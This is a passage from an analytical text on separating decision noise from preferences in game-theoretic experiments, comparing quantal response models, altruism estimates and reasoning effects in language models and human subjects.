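The largest published set of estimates for language models shows how hard it is to infer general ability from fitted parameters. Jia and colleagues had 22 models play 13 games, 30 times each at temperature 1. The games included zero-sum games, cooperation games such as the stag hunt, mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and games with hidden information. For every model and game, they estimated the two parameters of truncated QRE. They interpret τ, the average number of reasoning steps, as the model's reasoning ability, and γ, the precision that each step adds, as the influence of the context.

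GPT-o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and GPT-o1 in four, including ties. But the rankings changed sharply between games. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest τ of all 22 models in one zero-sum game, at 0.075, and tied for the highest in all three cooperation games. GPT-o1's τ ranged from 4.741 in that zero-sum game to 0.069 in a mixed-motive game.

The method probably exaggerates these differences. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 plays yield only one number, the share choosing each action, and many combinations of τ and γ fit it equally well. Suppose one action pays 1 more than the other whatever the opponent does, and a model picks it 75% of the time. Then τ = 0.69 with a very large γ fits exactly, but so does τ = 3 with γ at about 0.4. An analyst could describe the same choices as shallow reasoning without errors or as deep reasoning with many errors.

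When γ is very large and every level above 0 picks the better action, only level-0 players choose the worse one, and they do so half the time. The worse action's share is then e^(−τ)/2, so τ is just another way of writing that share. GPT-o1's τ of 0.069 is the value that 16 choices of the better action and 14 of the worse would give. A model that cooperated about half the time out of concern for the other player would get the same τ as one that chose at random.

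At the top of the scale, the value 4.225 appears in 12 of the 44 estimates for two games about coordinating with an opponent of unknown type. This is probably a by-product of the calculation, which adds up the choices of players at each level up to some maximum. If that maximum is level 10, raising τ at first improves the fit by reducing the share of random level-0 players, but eventually worsens it by moving players above level 10, where the formula ignores them. For a model that picks the same one of two actions all 30 times, the fit is best when τ¹⁰ = 10!/2, which gives τ = 4.225. The models that share this estimate may simply never have varied their answer, and they may have reasoned very differently.

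Jia and colleagues also asked the models without built-in reasoning to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), with mixed results. Claude 3 Opus's τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in one zero-sum game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperation game. GPT-4o's fell from 1.54 to 0.51 in the zero-sum game and rose from 1.97 to 4.225 in a coordination game. Jia and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps mainly when a model's reasoning is weak. But estimates from 30 choices are noisy, and unusually low ones tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. Repeating the original prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from noise.

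The study supports claims about how particular models played particular games. It can't establish that one model reasons better in general, because the method doesn't require τ to stay the same from game to game. A stronger design would give each model one τ and each game one γ, which fits the interpretation of γ as context. This would take 35 parameters instead of 572, and the analyst could test whether they predict choices in games left out of the fit. In the one game with a human comparison, 17 of the tested configurations had a higher τ than people, but Jia and colleagues warn against generalizing from this comparison.

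All 22 models are now outdated, but the problem persists in newer ones. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a fitted λ of 0 in one role of matching pennies and an infinite λ in the other.

### Error, a shifting objective or none

An analyst can't use choice frequencies to distinguish logit errors from independent shocks to valuations. But the analyst can often detect an agent whose whole ranking changes, or whose choices no ranking explains, if they compare its choices across different sets of options, payoffs and prompts.

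How coherent a language model looks depends partly on how strict the test is. In a lenient test, Buchanan and Foster took triples of portfolios in which a model usually preferred A to B and B to C, and checked whether it also usually preferred A to C. Eleven of their twelve models passed in at least 95% of triples, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, passed in 86%. Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test to other tasks, requiring a model to prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C, whichever is more frequent. The models they tested often failed.

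Variation in λ cannot cause a violation of the stricter condition. If the utilities are fixed, the probability of choosing the better option rises with the utility gap, even after averaging over different values of λ. The gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so A should beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C. A violation therefore suggests that the ranking changes or that the errors are correlated across comparisons.

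The next test changes the payoffs. Suppose that A's expected payoff stays the same, B's rises by 2 and C's rises by 1. Haile and colleagues prove that under invariance, B's probability can't fall and A's can't rise, while C's may rise or fall. A model with a constant bias towards the first option can still pass, because the bias is the same before and after the change.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the shocks. For two versions of a game, the analyst multiplies each action's change in probability by its change in expected payoff and sums the products. If the noise is the same in both versions, the total can't be negative. In the example above, if B's probability rises by 10 percentage points and those of A and C fall by 5 each, the total is 2 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15,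 so the agent passes. The full test applies similar inequalities to longer sequences of games. If the agent fails, either its noise depends on the payoffs or it is pursuing something other than those payoffs.

Adding an option can help to distinguish an agent whose objective shifts from one that has no objective. In Buchanan and Foster's test with a third, worse portfolio, Gemma 4's score corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between the original two, and Llama 3.1 8B's to a change of about 17%. The logit rule with fixed utilities allows no change, but an agent that draws its ranking at random from a fixed distribution could produce one, because the new option may take more choices from one of the old options than from the other. However, adding an option can't make such an agent more likely to choose an old one. If an old option's probability does rise, no fixed distribution of rankings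 can explain the choices, so analysts should record the probabilities as well as the odds.

Adding an action for one player in a game may also change how the opponent plays. Haile and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using an opponent whose payoffs do not depend on what that player does.

If the fitted formula has separate parameters for the noise and the objective, rewording the prompt can show which has changed. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, κ measures precision and β measures risk aversion. They varied the wording by describing the same portfolios in full sentences, in a compact format and with neutral synonyms.

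| | Original wording | Compact format | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, κ | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, β | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 8B, κ | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B, β | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, κ | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, β | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With neutral synonyms, Qwen's κ fell by 40% but its β changed little, so it seems to have pursued nearly the same objective less consistently. In the compact format, Llama's β fell almost to zero, so the model went from clearly risk-averse to almost indifferent to risk. Fitting one λ and one β to all three wordings would treat Llama's change of objective as noise.

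If the objective changes, a mixture of types may describe the agent better than a single λ. But a mixture can fit any frequencies in a single game. If Row plays Bottom 80% of the time, we can always suppose that 80% of the draws come from a type that only plays Bottom. The mixture therefore has to predict new choices better than a single type does. It is more convincing if the types also match something the analyst recorded, such as the order of the options or, for Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column in matching pennies, the argument in the model's reasoning. The analyst can then model how often each argument occurs and use λ only for the remaining variation among replies that use the same argument.

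## Separating noise from concern for other players

The fits so far assumed that players want only their own payoff. If a model gives up points to help the other player, such a fit counts the choice as an error and lowers λ. But the model may have other-regarding preferences, which means that it values each point the other player receives at some fraction w of a point of its own. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, the logit rule then becomes

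log-odds of cooperating = λ × (own gain + w × other's gain),

where both gains compare cooperating with defecting. A selfish player has w = 0, a player who counts both payoffs equally has w = 1, and a spiteful player has a negative w. A single cooperation rate gives one equation with two unknowns.

### One cooperation rate, many explanations

Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose players cooperate 30% of the time and expect the same of each other. Cooperating costs a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, or 1.3 on average. It gives the other player 3 or 4 more, or 3.7 on average. The log-odds of a 30% choice are −0.85, so

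−0.85 = λ × (−1.3 + 3.7w).

Selfish players (w = 0) with λ = 0.65 satisfy this equation, as do players with w = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, players with w = 0.3 and λ = 4.5, and even spiteful players with w = −0.2 and λ = 0.42. As w approaches 0.35, the λ that fits goes to infinity. A thousand more plays of the same game would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not help to choose among these pairs of w and λ.

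Cooperation rates above one half are more informative. For a selfish player, the bracketed term is always negative here, so the log-odds cannot rise above zero however noisy the player is. If a model cooperates 95% of the time and expects its partner to do the same, w must be above 0.64. This conclusion assumes that the equation includes every motive, but a familiar label such as "Cooperate" can also push the rate above one half.

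### Designs that separate λ from w

In the equation, reducing the cost of helping by one point raises the log-odds by λ, and increasing the benefit to the other player by one point raises them by λw. An experimenter who varies both independently can therefore estimate λ from the first effect and w by dividing the second effect by the first. The table shows the predictions from three of the pairs above when the game changes but the player's expectations about the partner do not.

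| | w = 0, λ = 0.65 | w = 0.2, λ = 1.5 | w = 0.3, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of cooperating halved | 40% | 53% | 89% |
| Benefit to the other doubled | 30% | 57% | 98% |
| Cooperating earns the player 1.3 instead of costing 1.3 | 70% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Nobody receives the benefit | 30% | 12% | 0.3% |

In the fourth row, selfish and generous players would both cooperate, so defections measure noise. In the last row, there is no other player to benefit from cooperation, so any that remains is noise. Both designs rely on λ staying the same when the game changes.

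*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used 121 payoff settings, many of them games of the fourth kind. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5, while the payoffs to a lone cooperator and a lone defector varied. If the lone cooperator gets 8 and the lone defector 7, for example, cooperating earns the player 3 more and the partner 2 more, whatever the partner does. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer with a single label, its cooperation was almost random across the whole grid. Its cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas was therefore poor evidence of altruism, since it defected about as often when cooperating was better for everyone.

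Clear patterns appeared once Llama reasoned before answering. In the final version, a second model also discarded replies that failed a logic check. This filter would inflate a fitted λ because it removes some of the errors λ is supposed to measure.

### Kindness and confusion in people

Economists first met this problem in public goods games, where each person in a group decides how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Contributing costs the giver more than it returns, so a selfish player who makes no mistakes gives nothing. Contributions can't be negative, so a selfish player can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity.

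In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to separate noise from concern for other players by removing the reward for kindness. He had 120 students play in groups of five that changed after each of ten rounds. A token was worth one cent if kept and half a cent to each of the five members if contributed. One third of the students played this standard game. Another third was paid only according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for first place down to 65 cents for last. Under this scheme, contributing could not increase the group's total pay, and contributing nothing was still the best way to earn more. The remaining students learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

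| | Share of tokens contributed | Students giving something |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 44% | 72% |
| Told their rank, paid ordinary earnings | 23% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni counted giving under payment by rank as confusion and the difference between the last two rows as kindness. By this measure, kindness accounts for at least 43% of the cooperation in the standard game. Telling people their rank without paying them by it also reduced giving, and that drop could reflect either kindness or confusion. Counting all of it as kindness raises the figure to 67%. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round but 14% in the last, so a single noise parameter for all ten rounds would not have described either round.

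The method could overestimate or underestimate confusion. Payment by rank may itself confuse people, and the method counted one student as confused although he understood the rules and gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance". But competing for rank might also suppress mistakes that people would make in an ordinary game. Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, still described the roles of kindness and confusion as poorly understood. A more direct way to remove kindness is to replace the other players with computer programs whose earnings go to nobody, although people may contribute to a program out of habit.

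Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, instead varied the cost to the giver and the benefit to others separately, and estimated both parameters. Each of 32 students divided 25 tokens between keeping and contributing in each of ten different games, without feedback. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed returned 2 or 4 cents to them and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of their group, which had two or four members.

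Players gave more when giving cost them less and when it benefited others more. In groups of four where each token given paid every other member 2 cents, cutting the giver's net cost from 3 cents to 1 raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens to 10.7. In pairs where giving a token cost 1 cent, increasing the partner's benefit from 2 cents to 12 raised the average from 6.7 tokens to 14.5. Selfish players with logit errors would not respond to the partner's benefit, and their average contribution could not exceed half their tokens, or 12.5.

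The best fit was w = 0.10 with a noise parameter of 19 cents, or λ = 0.053 when payoffs are measured in cents. On this estimate, a typical student would give up at most 10 cents for others to receive a dollar. When Goeree and colleagues gave each student a separate w, the estimates ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45. They had to leave out three students who never gave anything, because a range of values of w fits such behaviour equally well.

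A constant w misses part of the pattern. When it cost 3 cents to give a token, students gave 7.7 tokens if one person received 6 cents and 4.9 if three people received 2 cents each. The fitted equation predicts 6.4 in both cases because the total benefit is the same.

Another possible motive is warm glow, a satisfaction from giving that does not depend on how much anyone receives. Warm glow adds a constant to the value of cooperating, so varying the benefit distinguishes it from w. Goeree and colleagues found that warm glow added nothing significant once their model included altruism. They report that Palfrey and Prisbrey estimated a significant warm glow in 1997 and found no evidence of altruism, in an experiment where people chose whether to contribute or keep a token whose private value varied at random. So the motive researchers infer depends on the experiment, even with careful designs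 and real money.

### Estimating both for language models

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the most thorough attempt to separate noise from concern for other players in language models. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8 27B in three games lasting one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a partner each had 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

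- In a public goods game, the number was a contribution. The returns to the giver and to the partner varied independently, and contributing helped an environmental outcome in some versions and harmed it in others.
- In a collective-risk game, both players could lose part of what they kept unless their joint contribution reached a threshold. When the risk was high, contributing enough to reach the threshold could pay even for a selfish player.
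- In a common-pool game, the players drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so there is no need to guess what the model expects its partner to do. In an ordinary game, that expectation is a third unknown besides λ and w.

The fitted utility gives weights to the two players' earnings, the gap between them and the environmental outcome. These weights add up to a fixed total, ignoring signs, because doubling all of them would have the same effect as doubling λ. Choices then follow the logit rule, except for a lapse rate ε, the probability that the model picks an action completely at random. With n actions,

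P(a) = (1 − ε) × logit probability of a + ε/n.

Logit errors become rarer as the loss from a mistake grows, but lapses do not. If one of two actions is worse by 10 points, a player with λ = 1.5 almost never picks it by logit error, but a player who lapses 10% of the time still picks it 5% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a selfish player who lapsed 60% of the time and otherwise maximized perfectly would also cooperate 30% of the time. Abels and colleagues repeated some scenarios ten times to help measure both kinds of noise. They also allowed for discounting of later rounds, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last action.

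They fitted the same utility to 15 sets of menus based mostly on established tests of people's preferences. In some menus, the model divided money with a passive recipient. Others had no recipient, and the model chose between money for itself and an environmental cause.

When the models received no instructions about what to value, all three valued the other person's money about as much as their own in the menus (w near 1), but w was close to 0 in all three games. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round than the menu estimates predicted. Poor planning can't explain this gap, because the final round involves no planning. The models may have seen nobody to benefit in the games because a partner who follows a published rule looks like a program. Because w differed between the tasks, an analyst can't measure it with a sharing task and assume the same value when estimating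 λ from a game.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 written profiles, such as caring only about other people's earnings, and compared ways of predicting their choices in scenarios left out of the fit. Estimating preferences and noise together predicted better than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only the noise. On most measures, it also predicted better than fitting the preferences while assuming almost perfect maximization. The instructions still had a large effect. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings averaged 5% for profiles that called for no weight and 93% for those that called for full weight.

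Better prediction does not prove that the split between noise and preferences is right, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not establish a unique one. Their prior favours precise choice, with 95% of its probability on a λ above about 1 per token. When both explanations fit the data equally well, the estimate will therefore tend to attribute cooperation to preferences instead of noise. For example, if the only data were the 30% figure from the prisoner's dilemma, such a prior would favour the generous players with λ = 4.5 over the selfish ones with λ = 0.65.

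Some evidence suggests that preferences and noise can vary separately. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four older models divide points between themselves and another player at 25 different exchange rates. They scored how closely each set of choices fit with maximizing some utility function, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models averaged 0.968 to 0.999, at or above the range of averages from similar human studies. Giving the models personas, such as an occupation, changed their preferences but not this score. Replacing open answers with multiple choice lowered the score for the two smaller models. It also changed what all four models chose in about half of a set of other games, so estimates of w should be reported with the answer format used.

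### Steering a model towards generosity

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity and see which choices change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give to another. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into simpler features, to find the features that differed between the prompts. From these features they built a steering vector that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity while keeping the prompt neutral.

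Adding the vector moved the model's gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The same vector also changed play in games that were not used to build it. In a trust game, where a player can invest money with a partner who may return some of it, the average investment was 16% of the endowment without steering, 43% with the vector added and 3% with it subtracted.

A rise in average giving doesn't by itself show that w has changed, because more noise could also cause it. A selfish player who starts choosing at random will give away half the money on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the vector on three short arithmetic puzzles in which nobody else has a stake, and the answers hardly changed. This counts against a general increase in noise, though noise that affects only close decisions could leave the puzzle answers unchanged.

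The vector does not correspond neatly to w either. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the lowest offer that the model would accept. Rejecting an offer costs both players money, so someone who cared more about the other player's earnings should accept lower offers. A preference for equal splits explains both the larger gifts and the higher minimum offer.

### Why models cooperate less when they reason

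Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning made models less cooperative. They compared models with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials per game. The models came from four companies and have all since been superseded. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives 200. In their public goods game, four players can each keep 100 points or contribute them to a fund that doubles the points and divides them equally.

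| Cooperation without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, but GPT-4o's own cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when the prompt asked for 15 steps of reasoning.

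Less noise can't explain the large falls in cooperation. If GPT-4o cooperates 95% of the time under the logit rule, the bracketed term in the equation must be positive, and a higher λ would bring cooperation closer to 100%. Cooperation can fall below one half only if that term changes sign. Less noise could explain DeepSeek's results, because V3 already cooperated less than half the time. A selfish player who contributes 23% of the time would contribute 3% of the time if λ were almost three times as high, and a 3% rate is still consistent with observing no cooperation in 100 trials.

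For the OpenAI and Google models, a lower w would reverse the sign. But a change in w does not explain other results from the same study. GPT-4o's two cooperation rates imply a w of about 0.9. In the dictator game, where the player loses one point for each point given, a logit player with w below 1 should be most likely to give nothing. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99% of trials. No combination of λ and w can produce this result, because under the equation either the most likely gift is at one end of the range or all gifts are equally likely.

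A lower w alone doesn't explain the punishment results either. In one game, the model could pay 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else, and the victim got nothing back. GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. If reasoning had only lowered w, o1 would have given less weight to the offender's loss and punished more often than GPT-4o. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, the reasoning model punished more in this game but less in another, so no single change in motive accounts for all the results.

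Another explanation is that reasoning changes how the model interprets the task. Li and Shirado's prompts gave the payoffs but did not give the model a goal. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of reasoning steps ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which turned the game into a problem of maximizing its own points. Without reasoning, it may have treated the game as a question of how to behave towards others. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback produces the initial generosity. They link its decline with reasoning to the origin of reasoning techniques in programs built to beat human experts at games such as poker. Reasoning models may therefore treat a social dilemma as zero-sum, though they did not test this.

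Further experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could instruct the model to maximize either its own points or the group's total, and test each instruction with and without reasoning. If the gap disappeared once the goal was explicit, it probably came from interpreting the task differently. Adding games where cooperating earns the player more points too would show whether reasoning also reduces errors.

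### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All the designs above depend on assumptions about how the agent errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns goals into actions, including any mistakes. If nothing restricts the planner, any behaviour is compatible with any goal, so even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation isn't enough to identify its goal.

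In the equation for cooperation, for example, reversing the signs of λ and of both gains leaves the log-odds unchanged. The selfish player who cooperates 30% of the time could therefore be someone who wants to lose points and usually picks the wrong action. The logit rule excludes this reading only because it assumes λ is not negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't separate an agent's values from its biases by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. Another is that it has no goals and just follows its habits. Both are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a sensible account of someone's values and biases has to be longer.

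Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this step in a 2019 reply. He argued that similar reasoning would show that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which they seem able to do. The analogy casts doubt on the argument about simplicity, but not on the proof that unrestricted planners fit any goal.

A more practical reply is to learn the planner from data under weak assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that its goals in some tasks were already known. Learning the planner could recover goals better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations that made the planner learnable reduced accuracy by more than learning it improved accuracy.

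For language models, experimenters can come close to meeting the second assumption by telling a model what to value, as Abels and colleagues did with their profiles. If the model adopts the instructed goal, its remaining departures from that goal measure noise, and the analyst can apply that estimate to uninstructed play. But this requires the model to make the same kinds of error with and without an instructed goal.

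## Testing noise models against rationalizability and other rivals

Even when an agent's goal is uncertain, we can ask which theory best predicts its choices. Comparing rationalizability with logit QRE requires a score that works for both, because rationalizability predicts a set of possible actions but not their frequencies, while logit QRE gives every action a positive probability.

### Scoring sets and probabilities

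A theory that allows every outcome is never wrong, so counting correct predictions isn't enough. In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by its hit rate (the share of observations it allows) minus the share of all possible outcomes it allows. In matching pennies, M equilibrium allows 3/16 of all combinations of choice probabilities at k = 8 and 1/8 at k = 4. Of the six reasoning models in *Do Language Models Mix?*, four fall inside the allowed region at k = 8 and two at k = 4. M equilibrium therefore scores 4/6 − 3/16 ≈ 0.48 at k = 8 and 2/6 − 1/8 ≈ 0.21 at k = 4. Rationalizability allows every combination in both games, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

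This score can't handle logit QRE with a single λ, whose predictions form a curve that has no area and that real data almost never hit exactly. The alternative is to turn the set into probabilities. Suppose a theory allows a share s of the actions, and players choose an allowed action with frequency h. If we spread h evenly over the allowed actions and 1 − h evenly over the others, the average log-likelihood per choice exceeds that of uniform guessing by

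h log(h/s) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − s)).

In Ann and Bob's game, rationalizability allows two of Bob's three actions. If he plays the excluded action 6% of the time, the formula gives 0.22, meaning the theory assigns his choices about 25% more probability than guessing does. The error rate 1 − h is a free parameter, so rationalizability now has as many parameters as a logit model with one λ.

Extra parameters can only improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by subtracting 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, which is 2.6 for 200 choices.

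Wright and Leyton-Brown instead score models on games left out of the fit. They divide the games into ten parts, fit on nine, score on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. They run this procedure nine more times with new random divisions. Held-out scoring matters even for models with few parameters. A model's rank on the fitting data matched its rank on the held-out data only 45% of the time, and one model fell from fifth to fourteenth.

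### The traveller's dilemma

Rationalizability predicts a single claim in the traveller's dilemma. Suppose players can claim any whole number of cents from 80 to 200, and the higher claimant pays the lower a penalty of R cents. A claim of 200 is never a best response, because for any belief about the other player's claim, some lower claim does better. Once 200 is deleted, the same argument rules out 199, and after 120 rounds only 80 remains. This holds for every penalty above 1 cent.

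Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran this game in 1999 with penalties from 5 to 80 cents. Average claims ended close to 80, the only rationalizable claim, when the penalties were largest, and close to 200, the other end of the range, when they were smallest. Adding an error rate to rationalizability can't explain this pattern unless the error rate depends on the penalty.

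Logit QRE predicts that claims fall as the penalty R rises, but so do simpler models. A player who thinks all claims are equally likely does best by claiming about 200 − 2R cents, which is 190 for a penalty of 5 and 100 for a penalty of 50. The effect of the penalty is therefore evidence against rationalizability, but it doesn't show that players have the correct beliefs QRE assumes.

*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* helps separate these explanations by varying each player's penalty independently. If players reason one step from uniform beliefs, only their own penalty matters. In QRE, the other player's penalty matters too, because it changes what the other player is likely to claim. The change in players' own penalty accounted for the whole effect of changing both, which favours one-step reasoning. But when players' own penalty was low, raising the other player's penalty also lowered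 their claims significantly, so at least some people were thinking about the other player's incentives.

### Ten data sets and five models

One game can favour a theory by chance, so Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices by people in 142 games played without feedback. They compared Nash equilibrium, QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and quantal level-k, which combines limited steps of reasoning with logit errors. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose, so they added a chance of choosing at random to the Nash predictions.

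Nash equilibrium predicted worse than all five rivals on eight of the ten data sets, and its best fit treated well over half of all choices as random. QRE and noisy introspection predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on about half of the data sets and worse on most of the others. Quantal level-k predicted best overall, making the held-out choices about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely as uniform guessing did. That ratio is the product over roughly 1,400 choices in each test. The improvement per choice is about 20%, enough to raise the probability of the observed action from 33% to 40% in a typical game with three actions.

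The winning model's parameters did not match their intended interpretation. The fit put 32% of players at level 0, where players choose at random, although many researchers assume that hardly anyone is at that level. Level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, with payoffs measured in cents, but level-2 players behaved as if level-1 players' λ were only 0.05.

Level-2 players could be underestimating others, but Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the estimate of 0.05 resulted from a restriction in the model, which doesn't let level-2 players expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents. Believing that level-1 opponents are very noisy has nearly the same effect as expecting that mixture, so the estimate may reflect a belief in the mixture.

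They tested this idea with a model in which players know the true proportions of all lower levels, as in cognitive hierarchy, and everyone above level 0 has the same λ. It has two parameters instead of five and predicted held-out choices slightly better. Its best estimates were λ = 0.20 and an average of 1.12 steps of reasoning, which still puts 33% of players at level 0. In the 17 games that Rogers and colleagues studied, allowing errors at every level had reduced the estimated share at level 0 to 21%, so it is unclear how many people choose without thinking about payoffs.

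### When noise depends on the game

All of these models use the same λ for every game. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. They trained a neural network to predict the choice frequencies from the payoffs, with no theory of behaviour built in. They then rated each theory's completeness on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%.

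Nash equilibrium reached 24% completeness. A single step of reasoning with logit noise and risk aversion reached 82% with the same parameters in every game. Completeness rose to 97% when a neural network set the noise, the beliefs about others' noise and the depth of reasoning separately for each game. A version fixed at two steps of reasoning reached 96%, so most of the further improvement came from letting noise vary. Varying the noise in people's own choices mattered more than varying their beliefs about others' noise.

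Zhu and colleagues found that people were noisier in games that were harder to analyse, such as those with difficult trade-offs between actions or several steps of reasoning. They combined these features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less sure that they had chosen well, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). A λ estimated from a person's choices in easy games may therefore overstate their precision in hard ones. The study included only games with at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, so it does not cover matching pennies.

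### Correlated QRE

The models so far assume that players randomize independently. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption by building on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A hypothetical mediator draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution ρ and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying.

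Correlated QRE lets disobedience be slightly profitable. For every action a that player i might be told to take, and every alternative b, it requires

Σ ρ(a, c) × (uᵢ(b, c) − uᵢ(a, c)) ≤ γᵢ(a),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions c. The slack γᵢ(a) is zero in a correlated equilibrium. Many distributions usually satisfy these conditions, and the model predicts the one with the highest entropy. Because entropy is strictly concave, there is exactly one such distribution for any given slacks. With very large slacks, it is uniform play.

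Take matching pennies at k = 8 and set every slack to 0.5. Under uniform play, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4. A Row player told to play Bottom would gain 7 by switching to Top if Column plays Left, and lose 1 if Column plays Right. The left side of the condition is therefore 7/4 − 1/4 = 1.5, which is too much. The highest-entropy distribution that meets all the conditions is:

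| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 28% | 28% |
| **Bottom** | 12% | 32% |

Column plays Left half the time when Row plays Top, but only 27% of the time when Row plays Bottom. So the model predicts that the two choices are correlated, even though neither player sees the other's choice and the game has no mediator.

The conditions weight each gain by how often the action occurs, so they allow rare but serious mistakes, as an epsilon-equilibrium does when it limits only the average loss. Choosing the highest-entropy distribution answers Levine's complaint that epsilon-equilibrium makes too many predictions. But the main version of correlated QRE has a separate slack for every action of every player, which restores much of the flexibility.

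### People and language models in twelve games

Zhao and colleagues first fitted the model to data from the twelve two-action games that Selten and Chmura ran with people. In each of the 108 groups, four row players and four column players met at random over 200 rounds. Zhao and colleagues then collected 201,600 choices in the same games from six OpenAI models, all since superseded. The six are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each, although the paper calls them GPT-5.x models. Each prompt showed the payoffs, gave no history or shared signal, and asked for a single label.

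The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's observed frequency to its predicted probability. A perfect fit scores 0.

| | Distributions fitted | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Model against model | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against models | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

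Correlated QRE fits better in the first two rows, but it has four slacks in each game, while logit QRE has one λ. A game with four outcomes has only three free probabilities, so correlated QRE has more parameters than there are frequencies to explain. Zhao and colleagues measured fit only on the data they used to set the slacks.

For play between models, each distribution contains 200 pairs of choices, so the average advantage of 0.0073 amounts to about 1.5 units of log-likelihood. The Akaike penalty for three extra parameters is 3, which would reverse the result. The advantage also comes from one game, without which logit QRE fits better on average. Logit QRE fits better in seven of the twelve games.

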